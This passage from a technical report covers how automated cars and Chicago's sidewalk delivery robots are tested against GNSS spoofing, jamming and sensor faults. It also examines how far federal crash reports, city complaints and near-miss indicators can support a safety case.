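*Robust GNSS Systems for Automated Mobility* (Mendes and Margreiter, 2025) describes how the German test company IABG tests with moving vehicles. The method combines laboratory simulation with outdoor tests on a campus near Munich, where the national regulator permits controlled interference. A network of lidars around the site measures each vehicle's true path to within 2 centimetres. The lidars don't use satellite signals, so interference that corrupts the position under test can't corrupt the reference path.

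The company stores the sensor data, vehicle states and interference conditions in a synchronised database called the Experimental Twin. Engineers can repeat a trial in simulation with altered conditions or new vehicle software, without more track testing.

In IABG's spoofing experiments, positions drifted by 0.2 to 0.6 metres per second, depending on the receiver. If the fused position followed that drift, a detector would have only 0.5 to 1.5 seconds before the error passed Reid and colleagues' local-street limit of 0.29 metres. ESA's *Final Presentation “Cybersecure GNSS for Autonomous Mobility”* (2025) reports that a multi-antenna detector found false signals within 5 seconds in tests that included moving vehicles. After 5 seconds at IABG's drift rates, the position could be 1 to 3 metres off. The detector caught more than 95% of attacks in open surroundings, with false alarms below 5%.

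In Mendes and Margreiter's tests, the position error stayed below 2 metres when satellites, inertial sensors and lidar were combined, even when satellite signals disappeared for up to 20 seconds. That accuracy would keep a car on the right road but not necessarily in its lane. The outages were short, as a car at 30 miles per hour travels about 270 metres in 20 seconds. IABG sells testing services, and the white paper doesn't give the number of runs.

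The largest open-air trials take place at Jammertest, an annual event on the Norwegian island of Andøya, where mountains keep the interference away from the mainland. Public agencies transmit the signals, and companies bring their own equipment. *Jammertest*, by Levin, an engineer at the Norwegian Public Roads Administration, reports that at the first event, in 2021, three vehicles lost their positions under jamming and accepted false ones under spoofing, and only one warned its driver. Levin concludes that "testing just a receiver is not enough", because faults can occur at every level of a vehicle's hardware and software.

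The following year's event produced more detail, which the Norwegian Communications Authority's *Jammertest 2022* (2023) summarises:

- Parked cars displayed positions that moved around nearby mountain peaks. When the cars drove off, some displays jumped about as the system tried to correct itself, then returned to the false route.
- A positioning unit with motion sensors lost all satellite signals in a moving car. After about six minutes, its position was 150 to 200 metres off.
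- Some receivers recovered almost at once after interference ended, others took minutes, and some never recovered until someone restarted them.
- One receiver's spoofing warning switched off long before the spoofing stopped.

Recovery may be the most neglected of these problems. Some receivers began treating the false signals as normal and rejected the genuine ones when they returned. Many protections were also designed for interference that was either present or absent, and worked poorly as it began or ended. A test that starts with full interference and stops when the alarm sounds would miss both problems.

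Jammertest has since added a dedicated area for convoys of vehicles. In *Jammertest* (2026), the organising agencies explain that they publish the test catalogue and the transmission logs so participants can match their own recordings to each test. The agencies don't collect information about participants' weaknesses and rely on participants to publish their own findings. A company whose car failed has little reason to report it, so the published results can't show what share of vehicles would cope.

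### Eight failures and what counts as a pass

Tests for a safety case should assess what the vehicle does. The table applies that principle to failures from the earlier cases. The numerical limits are only examples, and each developer would have to derive its own.

| Failure to reproduce | Quantity to record | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt loss of satellite signals | Position error against distance travelled since the loss | A car stays in its lane and stops clear of traffic before its error reaches the alert limit. A robot doesn't start a crossing, and finishes one already under way |
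| Gradual drift, as in FusionRipper | Largest sideways error from the start of the drift until the vehicle rejects it or stops | No wheel crosses the lane line or kerb, whichever moment the drift begins |
| False position with healthy indicators, including at start-up | True error, stated uncertainty and distance travelled before any response | The vehicle doesn't enter a road or leave its permitted area because of the false position |
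| Recovery after interference | Time until the error is back below the alert limit, and the state of every warning | The vehicle doesn't swerve when signals return, and resumes normal driving only after an independent check of its position |
| Frozen or obscured camera, as in the VAIPOSA tests and the Tesla crashes | Distance at which the cameras can detect a test obstacle, and the monitor's estimate of it | The vehicle stops before the obstacle without human help |
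| Transparent obstacle, as in the Chicago shelters | Distance at which each sensor detects the glass, and the number of approaches on which all miss it | The robot never touches the glass, from any angle or with a false map position |
| Simultaneous faults | Time of each fault, fused position error and stopping place | The vehicle stops outside traffic lanes, crossings and kerb ramps |
| Fleet-wide loss, as in Wuhan | Vehicles stopped in traffic lanes at each moment, and the wait for an operator | No more than 20 of 1,000 cars block a lane at once, even without a network connection |

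A robot that never left its depot would meet all eight criteria, so each test also needs matching runs without a fault, in which the vehicle has to complete its trip without needless stops. Engineers should choose the software version and alarm thresholds before either set of runs and keep them unchanged throughout. Otherwise they could pass the fault tests with a sensitive monitor and the ordinary trips with a less sensitive one.

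The number of test runs depends on the type of failure. An abrupt loss of signal can happen at any point in a trip, so engineers can test it at random moments and estimate a failure rate. If 300 runs produce no failure, the rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For drift caused by an attacker, they should instead test the worst moment in each recorded drive.

Tests that combine faults should cover both orders and a range of gaps between the faults, including none. If a camera freezes ten seconds before the satellite signal is lost, the monitor has time to slow the vehicle. If both fail as the vehicle enters a tunnel, it may have no recent position it can rely on.

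The fleet-wide test can't involve a thousand real cars, but a developer can measure how long a few cars take to find a stopping place and use those times in the fleet simulation.

### How far the results transfer to the street

Developers usually learn more from a failed test than from a passed one. If a robot drives into the road during a bench replay of a real street, and the simulated fault is realistic, the failure casts serious doubt on the claim that the robot never does so. A thousand passes support that claim only for the conditions tested. Failure rates are the test results that apply least well to real streets, because test designers choose difficult conditions far more often than they occur there.

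Simulations usually fall short because of what their designers left out, such as reflections in the VAIPOSA tests. Replaying real recordings avoids this problem for the satellite signals, but the recordings have to be made where the vehicle's antenna would be. Beside a 20-metre building, a delivery robot's antenna 1 metre high and 2 metres from the wall loses every satellite less than 84 degrees above the horizon in the direction of the wall. A car's antenna 1.5 metres high and 8 metres from the wall loses only those below 67 degrees. An urban recording from a car could therefore make reception look better than it is for the robot, even on the same street.

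Cable tests have a similar limitation because the cable bypasses the antenna and the vehicle's body, both of which affect reception. The Warwick results varied with the antenna's orientation, so a bench result may not apply after a developer mounts the receiver under a robot's plastic lid, next to a metal cargo box. Over-the-air tests on the finished machine can check whether it does.

Test tracks provide real motion, braking and sensors, but usually in simple surroundings. Andøya has a seven-kilometre stretch of road with sharp bends, which test motion sensors well. It has no glass towers, so a vehicle that passes there has shown that it can respond to interference, but not that it can tell interference from signals reflected off city buildings.

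Combining methods can cover some of these gaps. Engineers could record a receiver's output during a laboratory or open-air attack, including its stated uncertainty and warnings, and then feed the recording into the software of a complete vehicle on a closed track. The vehicle would steer, brake and call for help as it would in service, and nobody would need to transmit a false signal at the track. This works best when the receiver operates separately from the motion sensors. If the two share a single filter, the receiver's output would depend on how the vehicle moved, so a recording from another drive would not match.

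Some failures also occur naturally on public streets. With a safety driver on board, a developer can drive through tunnels, past glass facades and into low sun, and compare the results with the simulator's predictions, which should be made beforehand. If the simulator predicts a maximum error of 0.2 metres at a crossing and the measured error is 0.5 metres, engineers shouldn't use the simulator to support an alert limit of 0.3 metres there, even if they can later adjust it to match the measurement.

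These comparisons need a true position that doesn't depend on satellites. Lidars can provide it on a small campus, but few cities would let a company install them on every block. ESA's *Successful development of a method to validate GNSS receivers for Autonomous Driving* describes an alternative from the German certification company NavCert. A helicopter photographs the test vehicle's roof, and surveyed points on the ground fix its position in the images. The method suits places with poor reception, though a helicopter is too expensive for routine checks and can't photograph a robot under a tree or an awning.

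Better recordings of real interference may also bring laboratory tests closer to street conditions. According to ESA's *Testnor GNSS Interference Service*, a project that began in September 2026 will record the transmissions at Jammertest, because genuine, well-documented recordings are hard to obtain. Laboratories could then replay this open-air interference. The recordings would still contain signal reflections from a Norwegian village, so a robotaxi company would have to combine them with signals from its own streets.

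## What incident records can support: federal crash reports and Chicago's robot complaints

Tests can't measure how often a failure will happen on real streets, so a safety case also needs records from actual operation. In the United States, what records exist depends heavily on the type of machine. Companies with automated cars must report certain crashes to NHTSA. The public record on Chicago's sidewalk robots is a mix of complaints, company statements, press stories and database entries.

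### Which crashes companies must report

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in 2021 because the crash information it received had been limited and inconsistent. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and binds a named list of companies, which had 106 entries in May 2026. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and supervised driver assistance, such as Tesla's FSD. A crash falls under the order if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before it.

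| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report |
| Property damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
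| Property damage of $1,000 or less | Report by the 15th of the next month if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report |

A company has to report an alleged crash even if it hasn't confirmed it, and a news story is enough to start the reporting period. The fine for a late or untruthful report can reach $27,874 a day.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact with actual or alleged damage, injury or death, so a robotaxi that follows a false position down the wrong street without hitting anything generates no report. Neither does a rear-end collision that injures nobody and causes $800 of damage. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the agency wanted to filter out many cases in which another vehicle hit a stationary automated one. Filtering them out reduces paperwork, but a light rear-end collision can be a sign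 that a car with a failed sensor is stopping in dangerous places.

Sidewalk robots fall outside the order for now, since neither Serve nor Coco is on the list. Avride is on it, but the order covers only vehicles made "primarily for use on public roads", and a delivery robot built for sidewalks probably doesn't qualify. Coco's newest model, which uses streets and bike lanes, comes closer to the definition, but Coco would not have to report its crashes until NHTSA added the company to the list.

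### A form with no field for position

The report form covers the crash scene in detail but contains almost nothing about the state of the vehicle's sensors. NHTSA's *SGO 2021-01 Data Element Definitions* (2025) lists more than 90 fields, some of which the third amendment has since removed. Companies report the road type, surface, lighting, weather, speed limit, vehicle movements and points of contact. No field records which sensors were working, the stated uncertainty of the vehicle's position or the true position error. California DMV's *Collision Reporting Template* refers companies to the same definitions, so it has the same gap.

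Some of the standard answers could mislead a researcher looking for sensor failures. The weather options include fog and smoke but not glare, so a crash while driving into low sun could appear as "daylight" and "clear", like one in perfect visibility. Companies also report on the form whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain. If a false position took a robotaxi out of its permitted area, the car's log would still show it inside, and a company that relied on the log would give the wrong answer.

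That leaves the narrative, a free-text description of the crash, as the only place for position data. When commenters asked for more detailed fields in 2026, NHTSA replied that companies could put relevant extra information in the narrative. NHTSA receives the full text, but a company can ask the agency to keep it confidential, along with the system's version name and the answer about the operational design domain. An outside engineer would need all three to work out whether another vehicle had the same weakness.

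The published data don't include mileage either. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that one company may have more crashes than another simply because its vehicles drive more miles. A company whose cars send data automatically also learns of crashes that a company relying on owners' calls might miss. In 2026, NHTSA declined to require companies to report fleet mileage because it uses the order as an early warning and can request more data when it investigates.

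The order works reasonably well for that purpose. Four crash reports led to the Tesla visibility investigation. In a safety case, a single report can refute a claim that a certain failure never happens, but reports can't establish a failure rate without data on miles traveled.

### What Chicago collects

Chicago's sidewalk robots operate under a pilot programme that the City Council approved in 2022. According to the City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Passes Chicago City Council*, each company needs an Emerging Business Permit, whose terms the city's business and transport departments manage jointly. The transport department told WBEZ (2026) that both departments review monthly reports from Coco and Serve. The city doesn't appear to have published those reports or the terms that specify their contents, so it is unclear whether a company must report a robot that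 enters a traffic lane and leaves it without hitting anything.

Residents can also complain through 311, the city's non-emergency line. In 2022, a city official told Supply Chain Dive that Chicago would probably assess the pilot halfway through and check 311 for complaints. But the city didn't create a 311 category for the robots until December 2025, as the GRASP Lab article reports, about a year after Coco's robots arrived. Any rise in complaints after that date could be due to easier reporting.

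Only parts of the city's records are public. A Chicago Tribune story republished by Government Technology describes a few entries, including a robot recovered from a canal and three that had flipped over. IBTimes Singapore reports that the city has published no totals for complaints, near misses or collisions. The canal entry alone does not establish why the robot ended up there. The robot might have had a false position, its cameras might have missed the edge, or someone might have pushed it in. Each explanation would count against a different claim in a safety case, and only the robot's logs could distinguish them.

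A petition to pause the programme has produced a larger collection of incident reports, because Josh Robertson, the resident who started it, included an optional field for them. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) puts the total at more than 350 by 8 December 2025, and a later story reposted on longform.social puts it at about 850. The reports come from people who already want the robots stopped, so they are a poor sample of public opinion, but they may still accurately describe what happened at a particular corner.

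According to CBS News, the most common theme in the Chicago complaints is obstruction, such as robots that stop in the middle of a sidewalk or crosswalk. These complaints are relevant to localisation because a robot that loses its position partway across a road may stop there. If a complaint gives a place and a time, the operator, Coco or Serve, could find the matching log and check whether the robot had lost its position.

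Serve says its robots have made hundreds of thousands of deliveries "without a single serious incident", quoted in CBS News' *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*. Serve's statement and the petition's hundreds of reports can both be true, because Serve doesn't define "serious" and a blocked crosswalk rarely injures anyone.

Public incident databases depend mostly on the press. The AI Incident Database has one entry for each of the two shelter crashes, each based on a single news report, and its editors created the Serve entry more than three months after the event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries. OECD's *AI Delivery Robots Cause Property Damage in Chicago* (2026) covers both crashes, and OECD's *Autonomous Delivery Robots Crash Into Bus Shelters, Causing Property Damage* covers them along with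 one in Valence. Counting entries across the two databases would therefore give four crashes in Chicago instead of two. These databases are better for finding kinds of failure that a developer hasn't considered than for counting failures.

The two systems would treat the same event very differently:

| Event | Robotaxi, under the federal order | Sidewalk robot in Chicago |
|---|---|---|
| Position wrong by 3 metres, with no consequence | No report | Company logs at most |
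| Enters the wrong lane or road but touches nothing | No report | A complaint, if a witness makes one |
| Stops on a crosswalk and blocks it | No report | A complaint, if a witness makes one |
| Breaks a bus shelter | Monthly report | Press stories, a company statement and database entries |
| Hits a pedestrian | Report within five days | No published reporting rule |

Neither system reliably captures an event in which many machines fail together without a crash. On 31 August 2026, a runner filmed several Coco robots crowding a Chicago sidewalk. Coco said a "deployment error" had made them reroute simultaneously as they left their station, according to ABC7's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). This small common-cause failure became public because a passerby happened to film it.

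### What one million miles can show

After its shelter crash, Coco said it was the first time in "more than one million miles of deliveries" that a robot had hit "a structure like this" (The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters*). If such crashes happen independently at a constant rate of λ per million miles, the probability of k crashes in one million miles is:

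P(k) = e^(−λ) × λᵏ / k!

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this good, or better, would have only a 5% chance of occurring.

- With no crashes, e^(−λ) = 0.05, so the bound is 3.0 crashes per million miles.
- With one crash, e^(−λ) × (1 + λ) = 0.05, so the bound is 4.7.

After one crash, the best single estimate is one crash per million miles, and the corresponding lower bound is 0.05 per million. For a fleet of 1,000 robots that each travel ten miles a day, the range runs from one crash in about five years to 17 a year. Coco called its crash a "rare, isolated event" in Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*. The mileage is compatible with that description, but also with much more frequent crashes.

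The figure of 4.7 applies only to a distance fixed in advance. If Coco instead counted miles until the first crash, the bound would stay at 3.0. This difference matters less than the assumptions behind both figures.

One assumption behind the bound is that the robots and their software stayed the same. Remote pilots drove Coco's robots until early 2026, so humans probably drove much of the million miles. If the current software had covered only 100,000 of those miles, and the crash had happened during them, the bound would be 47 crashes per million miles.

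The risk also has to be constant from place to place. If Coco moved its robots to streets with twice as many bus shelters, it should expect about twice as many crashes into shelters per mile, even if nothing about the robots changed.

Complete reporting and the definition of a crash also matter. AI Incident Database's *Coco Robotics* lists a robot that got stuck on railway tracks in Miami in January 2026. A train destroyed it after about 15 minutes. Coco blamed a "rare hardware failure" and said the robot wasn't making a delivery at the time. Coco's statement about the shelter was still accurate, because a train isn't a structure and the trip wasn't a delivery. But a reader who took it to mean there had been only one crash of any kind would have missed at least this one.

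The Miami record should also change what safety cases assume about stopping. A safety case might assume that a robot stalls on railway tracks once in 100 million miles. An operator that saw such a stall within one million miles would need a good reason to keep that figure, because it implies only about a 1% chance of a stall over that distance. Safety cases also commonly assume that staff can retrieve a stalled robot before it comes to harm, and in Miami they had about 15 minutes to do so. The simplest remedy is to remove railway crossings from the operational design domain unless staff can reach a robot before the next train.

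Coco's figure is even less informative about position errors because it doesn't count robots that entered the road by mistake. Such a count would be useful but limited. At eight crossings per mile, robots would make eight million crossings in a million miles. Even if they never entered the road by mistake, the upper bound on the rate of such entries would be about 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per crossing, nearly four times the illustrative limit of 10⁻⁷ for localisation errors.

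No amount of ordinary driving can show that a robot resists an attack nobody has tried. If the million miles included no spoofing, a clean record would be equally likely whether spoofing would succeed 1% of the time or 99%. Showing resistance requires deliberate tests, such as the FusionRipper experiment.

### Crashes missing from the record

The Tesla visibility investigation shows how crashes can go unreported even when a company is legally required to report them. In the document closing the preliminary phase, NHTSA wrote that limitations in Tesla's internal data and labelling had prevented crashes with the system engaged from being identified and analysed uniformly. The agency believes this "could have led to under-reporting" for parts of the period. It did not estimate how many crashes may have gone unreported or accuse Tesla of concealing any.

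NHTSA lists crash reports or news stories as the source for seven of the nine crashes in that investigation and Tesla as the source for the other two. None came from complaints to the agency. The two crashes sourced to Tesla may not have met the reporting thresholds, but a researcher who relied on public records would probably have missed them.

A company can count its fog crashes only if a person or program has labeled them as such. If the car's visibility monitor supplies that label, the count will miss crashes in which the monitor failed to detect the fog. NHTSA hasn't said that Tesla's labels work this way. Position errors could create the same problem. If a log contains only the car's own estimate of its position, a crash caused by a false position would look like a steering error. Engineers need an independent source, such as landmarks in the video, to label these crashes correctly.

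Missing reports raise the upper bound. If a company records only half of its crashes, the bounds for one million miles double to 6.0 with no recorded crashes and 9.5 with one. If it records one in ten, they rise tenfold to 30 and 47.

A regulator can estimate what share of collisions goes unreported by comparing two lists, a method biologists use to count animals. For instance, a company might report 20 collisions in a year and residents might report 15, with five on both lists. The company has recorded a third of the collisions that residents reported. If it recorded the same share of all collisions, the true total is about 60. Dramatic crashes are more likely to appear on both lists, which would make 60 an underestimate. Chicago already receives monthly company reports and 311 complaints, so it could try this calculation if the company reports include collisions.

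### Indicators that don't wait for a crash

Safety performance indicators can reveal a weakness before anyone gets hurt. Each needs a precise definition and a threshold based on the claim it tests.

One example is the number of disagreements per hour between camera and satellite positions. Suppose the operator counts every gap of more than a metre, along a given direction, when both positions have a stated uncertainty of 0.2 metres. If those uncertainties are right and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the typical difference is:

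√(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.28 metres

A gap of more than a metre should then occur in about one comparison in 2,500, or about once every 40 hours at one comparison a minute. If a robot records such a gap every hour, at least one of the two sources is probably less accurate than stated. A low count is less conclusive, because the two sources may not be independent.

Another is the number of late alerts per thousand trips. An alert is late if it comes after the robot has passed the last point at which it could stop before the kerb. The count must include alerts that never came, so the operator still needs a random sample of uneventful trips.

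In an invented example, a safety case allows one late alert per 1,000 trips. The fleet makes 1,000 trips a week, and one week it has four late alerts, exceeding that limit. At the allowed rate, chance alone would produce four or more in about 2% of weeks, or roughly once a year, so the operator should investigate without assuming that its safety claim is wrong.

The logs show that all four robots had received a software update that lengthened the position check from one second to 1.8. The safety case assumed that a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could begin the check 2.25 metres before the kerb and still stop in time. The longer check and the braking now take:

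1.5 × 1.8 + 0.75 = 3.45 metres

A robot that fails the check could therefore stop 1.2 metres into the road. The robot's position was correct in all four cases, so they don't disprove the top claim, that the robot doesn't enter the road on a wrong position. But the detection claim that supports it no longer holds for any robot with the new software. Until engineers fix the update, the operator could slow those robots to 1 metre per second near kerbs, which reduces the required distance to about 2.1 metres. No crash report would have revealed the problem if nobody was hurt and nothing broke.

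### Whether companies should report near misses

Companies don't have to send indicators like these to NHTSA. In 2026 the agency declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work. It estimates that each crash report takes two hours and that the industry spends about 19,200 hours a year complying with the existing order. It also prefers a definition of "crash" that leaves little room for judgement. A physical impact is fairly easy to recognise, whereas two companies could disagree about whether a robot that stopped half a metre from a cyclist had a near miss.

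Companies have reasons to keep records private. Competitors may learn how the software works from a detailed narrative. An attacker could use a list of crossings with frequent late alerts to find where detection is weakest. Video can compromise the privacy of the people in it. CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve* (2026) reports two class actions that accuse the companies of illegally collecting biometric information. A company that looks hard for near misses will also find more of them, so it may appear less safe than a careless competitor.

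The main argument for near-miss reporting is that crashes are too rare for operators to spot a problem quickly. Suppose a fleet has one crash and 200 near misses per million miles, and a software update doubles both rates. Over the next 100,000 miles, expected crashes rise from 0.1 to 0.2, which nobody could detect, while expected near misses rise from 20 to 40, which would be hard to overlook. This works only if the near misses have the same causes as the crashes. A count made up mostly of pedestrians stepping in front of robots would provide little evidence about localisation.

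Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026) argues that crash narratives help researchers and the public understand how a crash occurred, and objects to letting companies redact them. NHTSA replied that federal law bars it from releasing genuine trade secrets, though it keeps reviewing companies' confidentiality claims.

Security is a good reason to withhold exact locations and alarm thresholds, at least until the company has fixed the weakness, but not the number of late alerts per thousand trips. A company could replace its version names with codes, so that outsiders could compare crashes before and after an update without learning what changed. Keeping the answer about the operational design domain secret is harder to justify, since robotaxi customers can already find out much of where and when the service runs.

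American aviation offers a model for sharing the details. Pilots and air traffic controllers send confidential reports to NASA, which isn't their regulator, and NASA removes identifying information before it shares them. Robot companies could report near misses to a similar body, while regulators continued to receive crash reports directly.

Chicago's pilot ends in May 2027 unless the City Council acts, so the city could require better data as a condition of any extension. Coco and Serve would each report monthly figures for miles, crossings, wrong entries into the road and late alerts, using the same definitions. The city would also need the right to check those figures against a random sample of trips.
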